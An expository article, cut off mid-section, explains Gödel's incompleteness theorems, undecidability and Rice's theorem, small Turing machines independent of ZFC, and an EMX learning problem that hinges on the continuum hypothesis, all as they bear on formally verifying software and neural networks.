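# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the limits of proving learned systems correct

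## Truth, proof and what a verifier does

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a machine can check every proof. The first theorem is that in any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

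The theorems matter to artificial intelligence because people want to prove things about AI systems. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover all of them. Engineers have proved properties of ordinary software for decades, and researchers now try to do the same for neural networks, for AI agents and for the programs and theorems that AI systems write. According to several published arguments, incompleteness prevents such proofs, and sometimes it does. But a proof can also be out of reach because finding it takes too much computation. A faulty checking program can accept an invalid proof, and even a valid proof can establish a formal statement that differs from what anyone meant. Separating incompleteness from these other problems takes a modest amount of logic, most of it about programs that run forever.

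### Formal systems

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that an algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. An algorithm can then also tell whether a finished text is a valid proof. Finding proofs is harder than checking them. A computer can find any proof that exists by checking all texts in order of length, but if a statement has no proof, the search for one never ends.

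Such theories vary in strength. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is one of the weaker ones, with seven axioms for zero, taking the next number, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction, the principle that a property holds of every natural number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC, is much stronger and is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics.

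A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is worthless because a single contradiction lets it prove every statement. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a theory is sound only if everything it proves is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, illustrates the difference with someone who believes in a purple boogeyman on the Moon. The belief is false, but it may be consistent with the person's other beliefs about boogeymen. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. A statement that a theory neither proves nor refutes is independent of that theory. For example, the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

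### The two theorems

Gödel worked with a variant of the logic of *Principia Mathematica* and with extensions of it. A fully general statement became possible only in the mid-1930s, when Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Gödel gave exact definitions of an algorithm. In its modern form, the first theorem is that if a consistent formal system F contains Q, or Q can be translated into F, then some statement in the language of F is independent of F. Allowing translation extends the theorem to set theory, whose axioms are about sets rather than numbers.

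Gödel's proof starts by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a relation between numbers that F can check case by case. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves that G holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G. If F proved G, it could also verify that a proof of G exists. It would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. Showing that F does not refute G required a stronger assumption than consistency. To refute G, F would have to prove that some number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, no number does, and F can verify this for each particular number. A consistent theory might still prove that such a number exists. Gödel ruled this out by assuming ω-consistency, which means that F never proves that a number with some property exists while refuting the property for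 0, 1, 2 and so on.

J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. He replaced G with a sentence equivalent to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". Either a proof or a disproof of this sentence would make the system inconsistent, and showing this requires checking only the finitely many shorter texts, so it is enough to assume that the system is consistent.

For the second theorem, F needs slightly more arithmetic, roughly a theory called primitive recursive arithmetic, which lies between Q and PA. If such an F is consistent, it does not prove the arithmetical statement Con(F), that no number codes an F-proof of 0 = 1. The theorem also depends on how "proof" is expressed in the language of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under Rosser's altered notion, F can prove its own "consistency". A different theory may still prove Con(F).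 Set theory, for example, easily proves that PA is consistent, but that proof relies on set theory, whose consistency can also be doubted. Löb's theorem, a closely related result, identifies which statements of the form "if F proves A, then A" can be proved in F.

### From the halting problem to an unprovable truth

A shorter proof of the first theorem uses the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, and *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives the argument in a few lines. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Then we could use it to write a program H that takes a program p as input and halts exactly when p does not halt on its own text. If we run H on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible.

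Let T be a sound theory that can express facts about programs, and suppose that T proves or refutes every statement of the form "program p never halts" (with the input built into p). Then an algorithm could decide whether p halts by listing the proofs of T one after another until one ends in "p never halts" or its negation. The search would end because T proves or refutes the statement, and the answer would be correct because T is sound. But no algorithm can decide halting for every program, so some statement of this form is independent of T.

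In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, Aaronson applies this argument to any consistent theory, but consistency is not enough for the argument to work. PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent is a counterexample. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. But the theory proves the false statement that a program searching for a contradiction in PA eventually halts. Anyone who used the theory to decide halting would get that program wrong.

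*Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* repairs the argument with an easier task, which Aaronson calls consistent guessing. The input is a program M that may accept, reject or run forever. A solver must answer "accept" if M accepts and "reject" if M rejects. If M runs forever, the solver may give either answer but must still give one. No algorithm can do this. If one could, we could use it to build a program D that reads a program's text, runs the solver to get an answer for that program running on its own text, and does the opposite of the answer. Given its own text, D would reject if it accepts and accept if it rejects, so it would have to run forever. But D cannot run forever, because the solver always answers.

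If a consistent theory with enough arithmetic were complete, we could use it to build a solver. The solver would search for a proof or a disproof of "M accepts", and completeness guarantees that it would find one. If M accepts or rejects, it does so in a finite run that the theory can verify, so consistency rules out a proof of the opposite. If M runs forever, the theory may prove something false about it, but either answer is acceptable in that case. Since no solver exists, no consistent theory of this sort is complete. This gives Rosser's version of the theorem without assuming that what the theory proves is true.

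The second theorem comes from a similar program. Let P search through the proofs of F for one that settles whether P itself halts. If P finds a proof that it halts, it goes into an endless loop. If it finds a proof that it never halts, it halts. In both cases F could also prove what P had actually done, which would contradict the proof P found, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, the search finds nothing and P never halts. Aaronson asks why P does not find this argument in its search. It does not because the argument assumes that F is consistent, and F proves only the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then P never halts". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove that P never halts, P would find that proof and halt, and F would be inconsistent.

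Poonen states the step from undecidability to unprovability for classes of yes-or-no questions in general, not just halting. A class is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Now suppose a class is undecidable, and a program translates each of its questions into a statement of some theory, so that a proof of the statement means yes and a proof of its negation means no. Then at least one of these statements is independent, meaning that the theory proves neither it nor its negation. Otherwise, an algorithm could answer every question by searching through the theory's proofs. In fact, infinitely many of the statements are independent, because an algorithm could include a list of answers to finitely many exceptions. Either an independent statement or its negation is true, so a sound theory always leaves some true answer unproved.

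Undecidability in this sense is a property of a class of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is decidable, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

A decidable class can still contain a true statement that ZFC cannot prove. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example using a square grid of quantum particles, each interacting with its neighbours. The question is whether, at every grid size, some state of the whole grid minimises all the local interactions at once. For each fixed dimension d of a single particle's state space, there is a finite size L(d) such that a system that passes at that size passes at every size. An algorithm that tests one finite grid therefore exists, but no algorithm computes a valid L(d) from d. Shiraishi encodes in such a system a program that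 searches ZFC for a contradiction, so the system has the property exactly if ZFC is consistent. For that system's d, ZFC cannot prove that any particular number is large enough to serve as L(d). Decidability therefore helps anyone who wants certificates only if somebody has the algorithm and a proof that it works.

### Statements that something never happens

Many safety claims have the form "a given program never reaches a given state". Examples are the claims that a controller never issues a forbidden command and that a program never divides by zero. The simplest claim of this form, which logicians call Π1, is "program p never halts". Some statements in number theory are Π1 too. Aaronson describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. This program runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

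If a "never" statement is false, the program reaches the forbidden state after finitely many steps, and the record of that run disproves the statement. Even Q can check such a record. If the program takes inputs, the record must include the ones that caused the failure. No finite record of this kind can prove a true "never" statement, because the run so far doesn't rule out a later failure. So if a "never" statement is independent of a theory that can check finite runs, the statement is true, since the theory would have refuted it if it were false. Gödel's G is an example, because it is equivalent to the claim that a search for a proof of G never succeeds.

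This reasoning can seem to prove an unprovable statement. Poonen considers a polynomial equation with integer coefficients that someone could in principle write down, but for which ZFC can neither prove nor refute that an integer solution exists. The equation has no integer solution, because any solution would itself prove that one exists. But ZFC proves only that if ZFC is consistent and proves only truths about integers, then the equation has no integer solution. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove that condition unless it is inconsistent.

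J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Roger Penrose later, argued that minds are not machines because people can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, although the machine cannot prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that this argument fails. The Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and it is highly implausible that people can always see whether a given system is consistent.

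Incompleteness can leave a safe program without a proof of its safety, but an unsafe program's failure can always be shown by a finite run. This guarantee covers only "never" statements. The claim that a program halts on every input, or that a server eventually answers every request, is not a "never" statement, since no finite run shows that an answer will not come later. Goodstein's theorem has this more complicated form. It says that certain sequences of numbers, which may grow enormously at first, all eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods stronger than PA, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. We know the theorem is true from Goodstein's proof, and its independence from PA would not have been enough to show that. The independence of the continuum hypothesis also gives no hint of whether it is true or false.

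### Truth in the standard natural numbers

A statement of arithmetic is true if it holds for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which can be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. Logicians call this structure the standard model. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical statements, so arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If such a formula existed, the construction behind G would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

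Unlike truth, provability in a theory has a defining formula. The provable statements therefore cannot be exactly the true ones, so if the theory is sound, there are truths it cannot prove. Gödel first found incompleteness this way in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then worked hard to remove the notion of truth from his proof, because philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted that notion. Tarski's result also means that someone who relies on PA cannot state in a single sentence of arithmetic that everything PA proves is true. A stronger language, such as that of set theory, can express this, but it cannot define truth for its own sentences.

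Gödel's incompleteness theorems are consistent with his earlier completeness theorem, despite their names. By the completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms has a proof from those axioms. The Gödel sentence of PA is true in the standard model but false in some other structures that satisfy the same axioms, so the completeness theorem does not apply to it.

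One example of such a structure comes from the theory that consists of PA and the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, and by the completeness theorem some structure satisfies it. That structure contains an element X that acts as a code for a proof of 0 = 1. As Aaronson explains, the axioms make X larger than any number we can name, because otherwise we could check all the smaller numbers and find that none of them codes such a proof. Nonstandard models of this kind contain the ordinary numbers followed by infinitely large extra elements, and PA cannot exclude them. In such a model, a program that would never halt on a real computer may "halt" after X steps.

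### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a description of a system and a specification, which formally states what the system must do or avoid. It returns one of three answers: the system meets the specification, the system violates it, or no verdict. It does not check whether the specification captures what people wanted.

A verifier is sound if its definite answers are always correct. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer on the questions it is meant for. Either property is cheap alone. A verifier that always returns "no verdict" is sound, and one that approves every system is complete. A verifier with both properties decides its class of questions, so on an undecidable class no verifier has both, and designers who want to trust the approvals must put up with some "no verdict" answers. (A complete verifier and a complete theory are different things. A verifier can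 be complete on a narrow class of questions even if its designers justify it in ZFC, which is an incomplete theory.)

Many questions about programs are undecidable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" roughly means decidable. Sakharov writes in the online reference work MathWorld that, for programs, only trivial properties are algorithmically decidable. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. The theorem concerns what a program computes, not its text, so "has fewer than a thousand lines" is still decidable.

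No algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of what programs compute, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Suppose an algorithm decided such a property S, and suppose a program that never produces output lacks S. (If it has S, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let g be a program that has S. To find out whether a program p halts, we can write a new program that runs p, discards the result and then behaves like g. If p halts, the new program computes what g computes and so has S. If p runs forever, the new program never produces output and so lacks S. Running the algorithm for S on the new program would therefore decide whether p halts.

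Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must judge every possible program. It doesn't rule out a verifier for a restricted class of programs, or a proof about one particular program, which may have been written with the proof in mind. The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so once all its inputs are fixed, one can in principle determine whether it will never do something by following the run until a state repeats. There may be too many states for anyone to finish, but that is a practical limit unrelated to Gödel's theorems. Rice's theorem also doesn't limit the checking of certificates. An algorithm can always check a given proof that a system meets its specification, because formal systems are defined so that their proofs can be checked mechanically.

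### Two common misreadings

Gödel's theorem concerns one formal system at a time and does not show that there are truths nobody can ever prove. Any statement that F cannot prove has a one-line proof in the system that adds the statement to F as an axiom, though this proof convinces only those who accept the axiom. The limit matters more for ZFC, which covers the methods that mathematicians ordinarily accept. Proving an arithmetical truth beyond ZFC requires a principle that they do not yet all regard as beyond question. Adding axioms does not end the incompleteness either, because every consistent extension of Q is incomplete as long as an algorithm can recognise its axioms.

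The other misreading applies the theorems to any set of rules. B. Meltzer, who translated Gödel (1931) into English, writes in the preface that the limit applies to systems that can express addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The theory must also be consistent, and an algorithm must be able to recognise its axioms. A theory that lacks any one of these properties can be complete. An inconsistent theory, for example, proves everything. If no algorithm had to recognise the axioms, one could take all the truths of arithmetic as axioms and have a complete and consistent theory, though nobody could check a proof in it. Some theories with less arithmetic, such as that of addition without multiplication, are also complete. Legal codes, company safety policies and neural networks are not formal systems. A neural network computes outputs from inputs and proves nothing. Incompleteness becomes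 relevant to a network only when somebody writes down a precise claim about it and chooses a theory in which to prove that claim.

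## A program and a learning problem that set theory cannot settle

Gödel's theorem implies that ZFC leaves some statements open, but not that any of them resembles a claim somebody would want certified. Two explicit examples come fairly close. One is the claim that a particular small program never halts. The other, from the mathematical theory of machine learning, is the claim that a learner can succeed at a certain task from a limited number of examples.

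### A machine that searches for a contradiction

A Turing machine is a very simple computer with an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. It is always in one of finitely many states. For each state and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with n states has a table of 2n entries, so the number of states is a fair measure of the program's length. All the machines below start on a tape of zeros.

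For any formal system, a machine can generate the system's proofs one after another and halt if one ends in 0 = 1. ZFC proves that Con(ZFC) is equivalent to the statement that the machine for ZFC never halts. So by the second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. For decades nobody knew how small such a machine could be.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave an explicit machine with 7,910 states. It tests a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching for a contradiction directly. In correspondence from Ligocki and House, two researchers on small Turing machines, House points out that its independence therefore depends on Friedman's claim about that statement. Friedman has published no proof of the claim, according to BusyBeaverWiki's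 *Logical independence*. Stefan O'Rear avoided the problem in the same month with a machine of 1,919 states that looks for contradictions in set theory itself. BusyBeaverWiki lists the records since then, of which these are the main ones:

| States | Date | Discoverer | Known computer-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | no |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
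| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes |

The smallest machine on record in early November 2026 had 215 states. The last column matters because these tables are hard to get right. When the record was 432 states, Ligocki considered all the results vulnerable to minor bugs. The three newest machines come with proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

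Part of the saving comes from searching a shorter list of axioms than ZFC's. House explains why this works for O'Rear's and Wade's machines, which leave out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity (which forbids, among other things, a set that contains itself). Given a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without choice, one can restrict every "for all sets" and "there is a set" in it to the sets that can be built up in stages from the empty set. Each restricted axiom of ZF is a theorem of ZF without regularity, so the result proves a contradiction in the smaller theory. A similar restriction, to the constructible sets, turns a contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF. The three theories are therefore consistent or inconsistent together, and a machine that searches for a contradiction in the smallest also settles whether ZFC is consistent. According to theHigherGeometer (2026),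 an account on the social network Mastodon, Glazer's 230-state machine goes further and uses a theory that seems to have just one axiom schema, a template that generates all the axioms.

A smaller machine doesn't always lower the record. On 16 November 2026, a contributor using ChatGPT found a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. According to an announcement quoted by theHigherGeometer, the result comes with a proof in Lean, another proof assistant, that New Foundations has the same strength as a variant called NFU + Infinity. ZFC proves that variant consistent, so it also proves that the 192-state machine runs forever.

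### Small programs that mathematicians have settled

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting. Anyone who knows BB(n) can decide whether a given n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt.

If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215). Suppose it proved that BB(215) equals some particular number b. ZFC can verify what the contradiction-searching machine does in its first b steps, because that is a finite calculation. If ZFC is consistent, the machine is still running after those steps. ZFC would then prove that the machine never halts, and hence that ZFC is consistent, which the second theorem rules out.

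At the other end of the scale, a group of researchers has proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870. The proof, written in Coq, covers 181,385,789 machines and gave the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years, according to Feedbagel's *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*. Programs called deciders handle most of the machines. Each decider recognises one kind of endless behaviour, such as a repeating pattern on the tape, and comes with a proof that its verdicts are correct. In the terms used earlier, every decider is sound but incomplete. None of the deciders could settle about a dozen of the machines, so people wrote separate proofs for those. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, and the parts covering the last two machines were translated within eleven days, as BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records.

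Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, the BB(5) proof can be carried out in ZF. ZFC can therefore settle whether any machine with up to five states halts, and the first Busy Beaver number whose value it cannot prove lies between BB(6) and BB(215). Its exact position is a matter of guesswork. Aaronson once conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20), and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he tentatively suggested BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9).

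BB(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it requires solving a hard mathematical problem about a six-state machine called Antihydra, which resembles the Collatz conjecture. (The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Nobody has shown that the Antihydra problem is independent of any axiom system. Failure to find a proof, whether about Antihydra or a short piece of control software, is only weak evidence that none exists.

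Even very short programs with no visible connection to logic can have properties that are independent of theories weaker than ZFC. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) gives a few lines of code for the Laver function, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 on the inputs 0 to 3. Its value at 4 is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved, assuming a very strong axiom about infinite sets called I3, that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that the function has a value for every input, and the FrenzyMath team checked the proof in Lean. The result concerns PA, not ZFC, but it shows that, if I3 holds, a standard theory can fail to prove that a program always halts even when the program does not search for contradictions.

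### A controller that is safe but has no proof in ZFC

It is easy to turn the 215-state machine, which we can call M, into a safety problem. Imagine a controller for a valve that must stay shut:

```
repeat forever:
    run M for one more step
    if M has halted: open the valve
    otherwise: keep the valve shut
```

The specification is that the controller never opens the valve. This is a "never" statement, and ZFC proves that it holds if and only if M never halts, which is to say if and only if ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the controller is safe and ZFC cannot prove it. (ZFC does not prove the controller unsafe either, as long as it never proves that a program halts when in fact it doesn't.)

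Incompleteness prevents a certificate here, and no amount of computing power would help find a ZFC proof. But the limit comes from how the program is written rather than from what it does. If ZFC is consistent, a controller whose only instruction is "keep the valve shut" behaves identically, and its safety has a one-line proof. An engineer who couldn't certify the original program would delete M, leaving this simpler controller.

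The example also assumes an endless tape. If M had a fixed amount of memory, and the controller kept the valve shut when that memory ran out, ZFC could settle whether the controller is safe, as it can for any finite machine. The only obstacle would be the length of the proof.

### Adding an axiom

Whether a statement can be proved depends on the theory. The controller's safety has a short proof in ZFC + Con(ZFC), which is ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. M halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC, and by the new axiom there is none, so M never halts and the controller never opens the valve.

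Accepting the new axiom requires very little extra trust for "never" statements, even though it is more or less the thing to be proved. ZFC can refute any false "never" statement by checking the run that breaks it. So if ZFC is consistent, every "never" statement it proves is true. The converse also holds, because an inconsistent ZFC would prove every statement, including false "never" statements. Anyone who relies on ZFC for safety proofs in general is therefore already assuming that it is consistent, and has no good reason to refuse the extra axiom.

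Some other additions would be mistakes, such as the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. As in the earlier example with PA, the resulting theory is consistent if ZFC is, but it proves that the valve will one day open.

People who check proofs by computer often already work in a theory stronger than ZFC. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. These are infinite sizes so large that the existence of even one implies that ZFC is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved the stronger result that Lean and this extension of ZFC prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The extension proves "M never halts", which is a statement of this kind, so Lean can prove it too.

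*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) showed that this doesn't require Lean's full strength. It proved in about 2,000 lines of Lean that ZF is consistent, assuming only the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so that theorem and a proof that M searches for contradictions in ZFC are enough to certify the valve controller.

Lean also has limits. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus an axiom about subtle cardinals, which are still larger infinite sizes. If that theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but Lean cannot prove that it never halts. A further axiom would settle the question for that machine, but the enlarged theory would be unable to settle it for another, and the grounds for believing the axioms become less familiar at each step.

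### A learning problem that depends on the size of the continuum

The second example is a learning task that Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) called EMX in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*. A later version of the work, published in 2019, gives the full name as "estimating the maximum". Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, retells their motivating story. A website has a stock of advertisements, each of interest to a certain set of visitors. The owner wants to show the advertisement most likely to interest the next visitor, but has only a sample of past visits and doesn't know how likely each visitor is to turn up.

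In general, there is a domain X, a family F of subsets of X and an unknown probability distribution P on X. A learner is a function G that receives a sample S of m points, drawn independently from P, and returns a set in F. It should return a set whose probability is close to Opt(P), the highest that sets in F can reach or approach. F is EMX-learnable if for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there are a sample size m and a learner G such that, for every distribution P,

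Pr[ Opt(P) − P(G(S)) ≥ ε ] ≤ δ.

The sample size m may depend on ε and δ but not on P.

In the independent case, X is the interval of real numbers from 0 to 1, and F consists of all its finite subsets. Ben-David and colleagues allow only distributions that put all their probability on a countable set of points, meaning points that one can list as first, second and so on. Some finite set then contains as close to all of the probability as one likes, so Opt(P) = 1. The learner must return a finite set that contains nearly all the probability. Returning the sample is not enough, because if P is spread evenly over a million points and the learner sees a hundred, it must also name most of the points it has not seen.

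Ben-David and colleagues translated this into a game about compression. Alice receives a finite set S of points from X. She sends Bob at most k of them, and Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of S. They agree on a strategy beforehand, and k must stay the same however large S is. If X is the set of natural numbers, k = 1 is enough, because Alice can send the largest number in S and Bob can reply with all the numbers up to it.

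A strategy for the game can be turned into a learner. The learner takes every group of at most k points in its sample, works out Bob's reply to each group, and returns the union of the replies. Suppose m + 1 points are drawn and one, chosen at random, is hidden from the learner. Alice could compress all m + 1 points to k of them. Unless the hidden point is among those k, the learner's sample contains every point Alice would send, so the union includes Bob's reply to them, which contains the hidden point. The chance of missing a new point is therefore at most k/(m + 1), which shrinks as the sample grows.

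A learner also gives Alice and Bob a strategy. Suppose the learner needs d points to capture at least two thirds of the probability most of the time. Take a finite set S with more than 3d/2 points, and let P be spread evenly over S. A sample of d points makes up less than two thirds of S, so for some sample the learner's answer must include a point of S outside the sample. Alice can leave that point out, because Bob can recover it by running the learner on the points that remain. She repeats this until at most 3d/2 points are left, and Bob recovers the missing points by applying the learner repeatedly. So the finite subsets of X are learnable exactly when Alice and Bob can win with some fixed k.

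Whether they can win depends only on how many points X has. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, then ℵ₂ and so on. If X has size ℵ₁, two points are enough. We can order X so that every point has only countably many points before it, and fix a numbered list of those earlier points for each point. Alice sends x, the last point of S in this order, and the other point of S furthest along x's list. Bob replies with x and the points on its list up to and including the other point Alice sent. Repeating this argument shows that k + 1 points are enough for size ℵₖ.

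Alice and Bob cannot succeed with fewer points. Suppose they could always compress k + 1 points of X to k, and let Y be an infinite subset of X that is smaller than X. Bob's replies to points from Y together contain no more points than Y does, so some point x of X appears in none of them. Now give Alice k points of Y together with x. She has to send x, since Bob would never name it otherwise, so she can send only k − 1 of the points from Y. They can therefore compress k points of Y to k − 1. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller infinite sets reduces the number of points Alice sends by one each time. If X is too large for the original k, this eventually gives an infinite set on which Alice sends nothing. Bob would then have to name one finite set containing every point she might hold, which is impossible.

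The interval from 0 to 1 has as many points as the whole real line, and this size is called the continuum. Under the continuum hypothesis, the continuum is ℵ₁ and Alice needs to send only two points. If it is ℵ₂, she needs to send three, and the class is still learnable. Learning is impossible only if the continuum is larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Work by Gödel and Paul Cohen implies that ZFC, if consistent, rules out neither ℵ₁ nor a size beyond that whole sequence. So ZFC can neither prove nor refute that the class is learnable.

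The main consequence for learning theory is that EMX has no counterpart of the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, and a class is learnable in the standard (PAC) sense exactly when this number is finite. Finitely many points and classifiers are enough to show that the dimension is at least d. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no quantity whose lower bounds can be shown this way can characterise EMX learning. Their result does not affect PAC learnability.

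### Learners that nobody could run

One objection is that the definition counts any function as a learner, even if no algorithm can compute it. The strategy for size ℵ₁ uses an ordering of the real numbers that exists by the axiom of choice, but the axiom gives no procedure for comparing two numbers in that ordering.

The independence disappears if learners must be measurable, a mild condition that standard probability theory requires of functions. To see why, let P be spread evenly over N points drawn uniformly at random from the interval. Given m of these points, a learner returns a finite set. The other points were drawn independently, so the chance that any of them lies in that set is zero. The learner therefore captures at most m/N of the probability, and it fails if N is much larger than m. This argument assumes nothing about the size of the continuum, so ZFC proves that no measurable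 learner succeeds. Any learner that exists under the continuum hypothesis is therefore non-measurable, and nobody could program it.

The result also depends on the domain X. If X is finite, the learner can return all of X and be right every time. Numbers stored in a fixed number of bits form a finite domain, so this case covers every real data set. Even if the numbers could have any finite length, there would be only countably many of them, and Alice's one-point strategy would give a learner that is easy to program. Ben-David and colleagues wrote that their example "may not arise in practical ML applications". Their theorem does not bear on whether somebody can prove a property of a trained network, whose inputs and weights are finite strings of bits.

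Learning theory also has algorithmic limits that don't depend on the continuum hypothesis. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, distinguishes between independence from ZFC and algorithmic undecidability, a distinction that the title of the 2019 version, *Learnability can be undecidable*, blurs. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a learner can succeed, either in standard binary classification or in two models of online learning, where examples arrive one at a time. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) extends this to many families of classes that a program can list, showing that the question of which classes are learnable is either trivial or undecidable. By the step from undecidability to unprovability described earlier,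 a sound theory that can express these questions must leave some of them open. But the questions cover every class in an infinite family, and someone who trains a system can usually choose a class whose learnability is already known.

### Whether the two statements are true or false

M either halts after some finite number of steps or runs forever, and if ZFC is consistent, it runs forever. A few logicians worry about an argument, mentioned in an appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018), that the "natural numbers" ZFC describes might include nonstandard ones. In that case, ZFC might prove that a machine halts when it actually runs forever. That would be a reason to distrust some of ZFC's theorems about halting, but the machine's behaviour would still be definite.

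The continuum hypothesis is different, because philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether it has a truth value. Gödel held that it does. In his 1947 essay *What is Cantor's continuum problem?* he argued that sets form a definite reality, so if the accepted axioms cannot settle the hypothesis, they describe that reality incompletely, and mathematicians should look for better ones. On this view, the finite subsets of the interval either are or are not EMX-learnable, and we may one day find out which.

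Solomon Feferman disagreed, arguing that the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is too vague to give the hypothesis a definite meaning, although he accepted that statements about the natural numbers are definitely true or false. Joel David Hamkins rejects a single answer for another reason. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2012), he argues that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets. The hypothesis holds in some and fails in others, and mathematicians already understand well how that happens. On both views, there is no hidden fact about EMX-learnability that a better theory could uncover.

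The proofs that the two statements are independent reflect this difference. One proof by Ben-David and colleagues compares two models of set theory that contain the same natural numbers and the same real numbers. The class of finite sets is learnable in only one of the models, but M does the same thing in both. New axioms also help more with the program than with the learning problem. Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the usual large cardinal axioms, such as those about inaccessible cardinals, do not settle the continuum hypothesis. An axiom strong enough to certify the valve controller can therefore leave the learning problem unsettled.

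## A collision-avoidance network whose properties can all be decided

The learning problem depended on the size of an infinite domain, but questions about a trained network are more concrete. For one common type of network, incompleteness is not an obstacle, because a single theory can decide every question that engineers usually ask about the network's outputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

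*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 small collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs give the distance between the aircraft and an intruder, their relative angles and their speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

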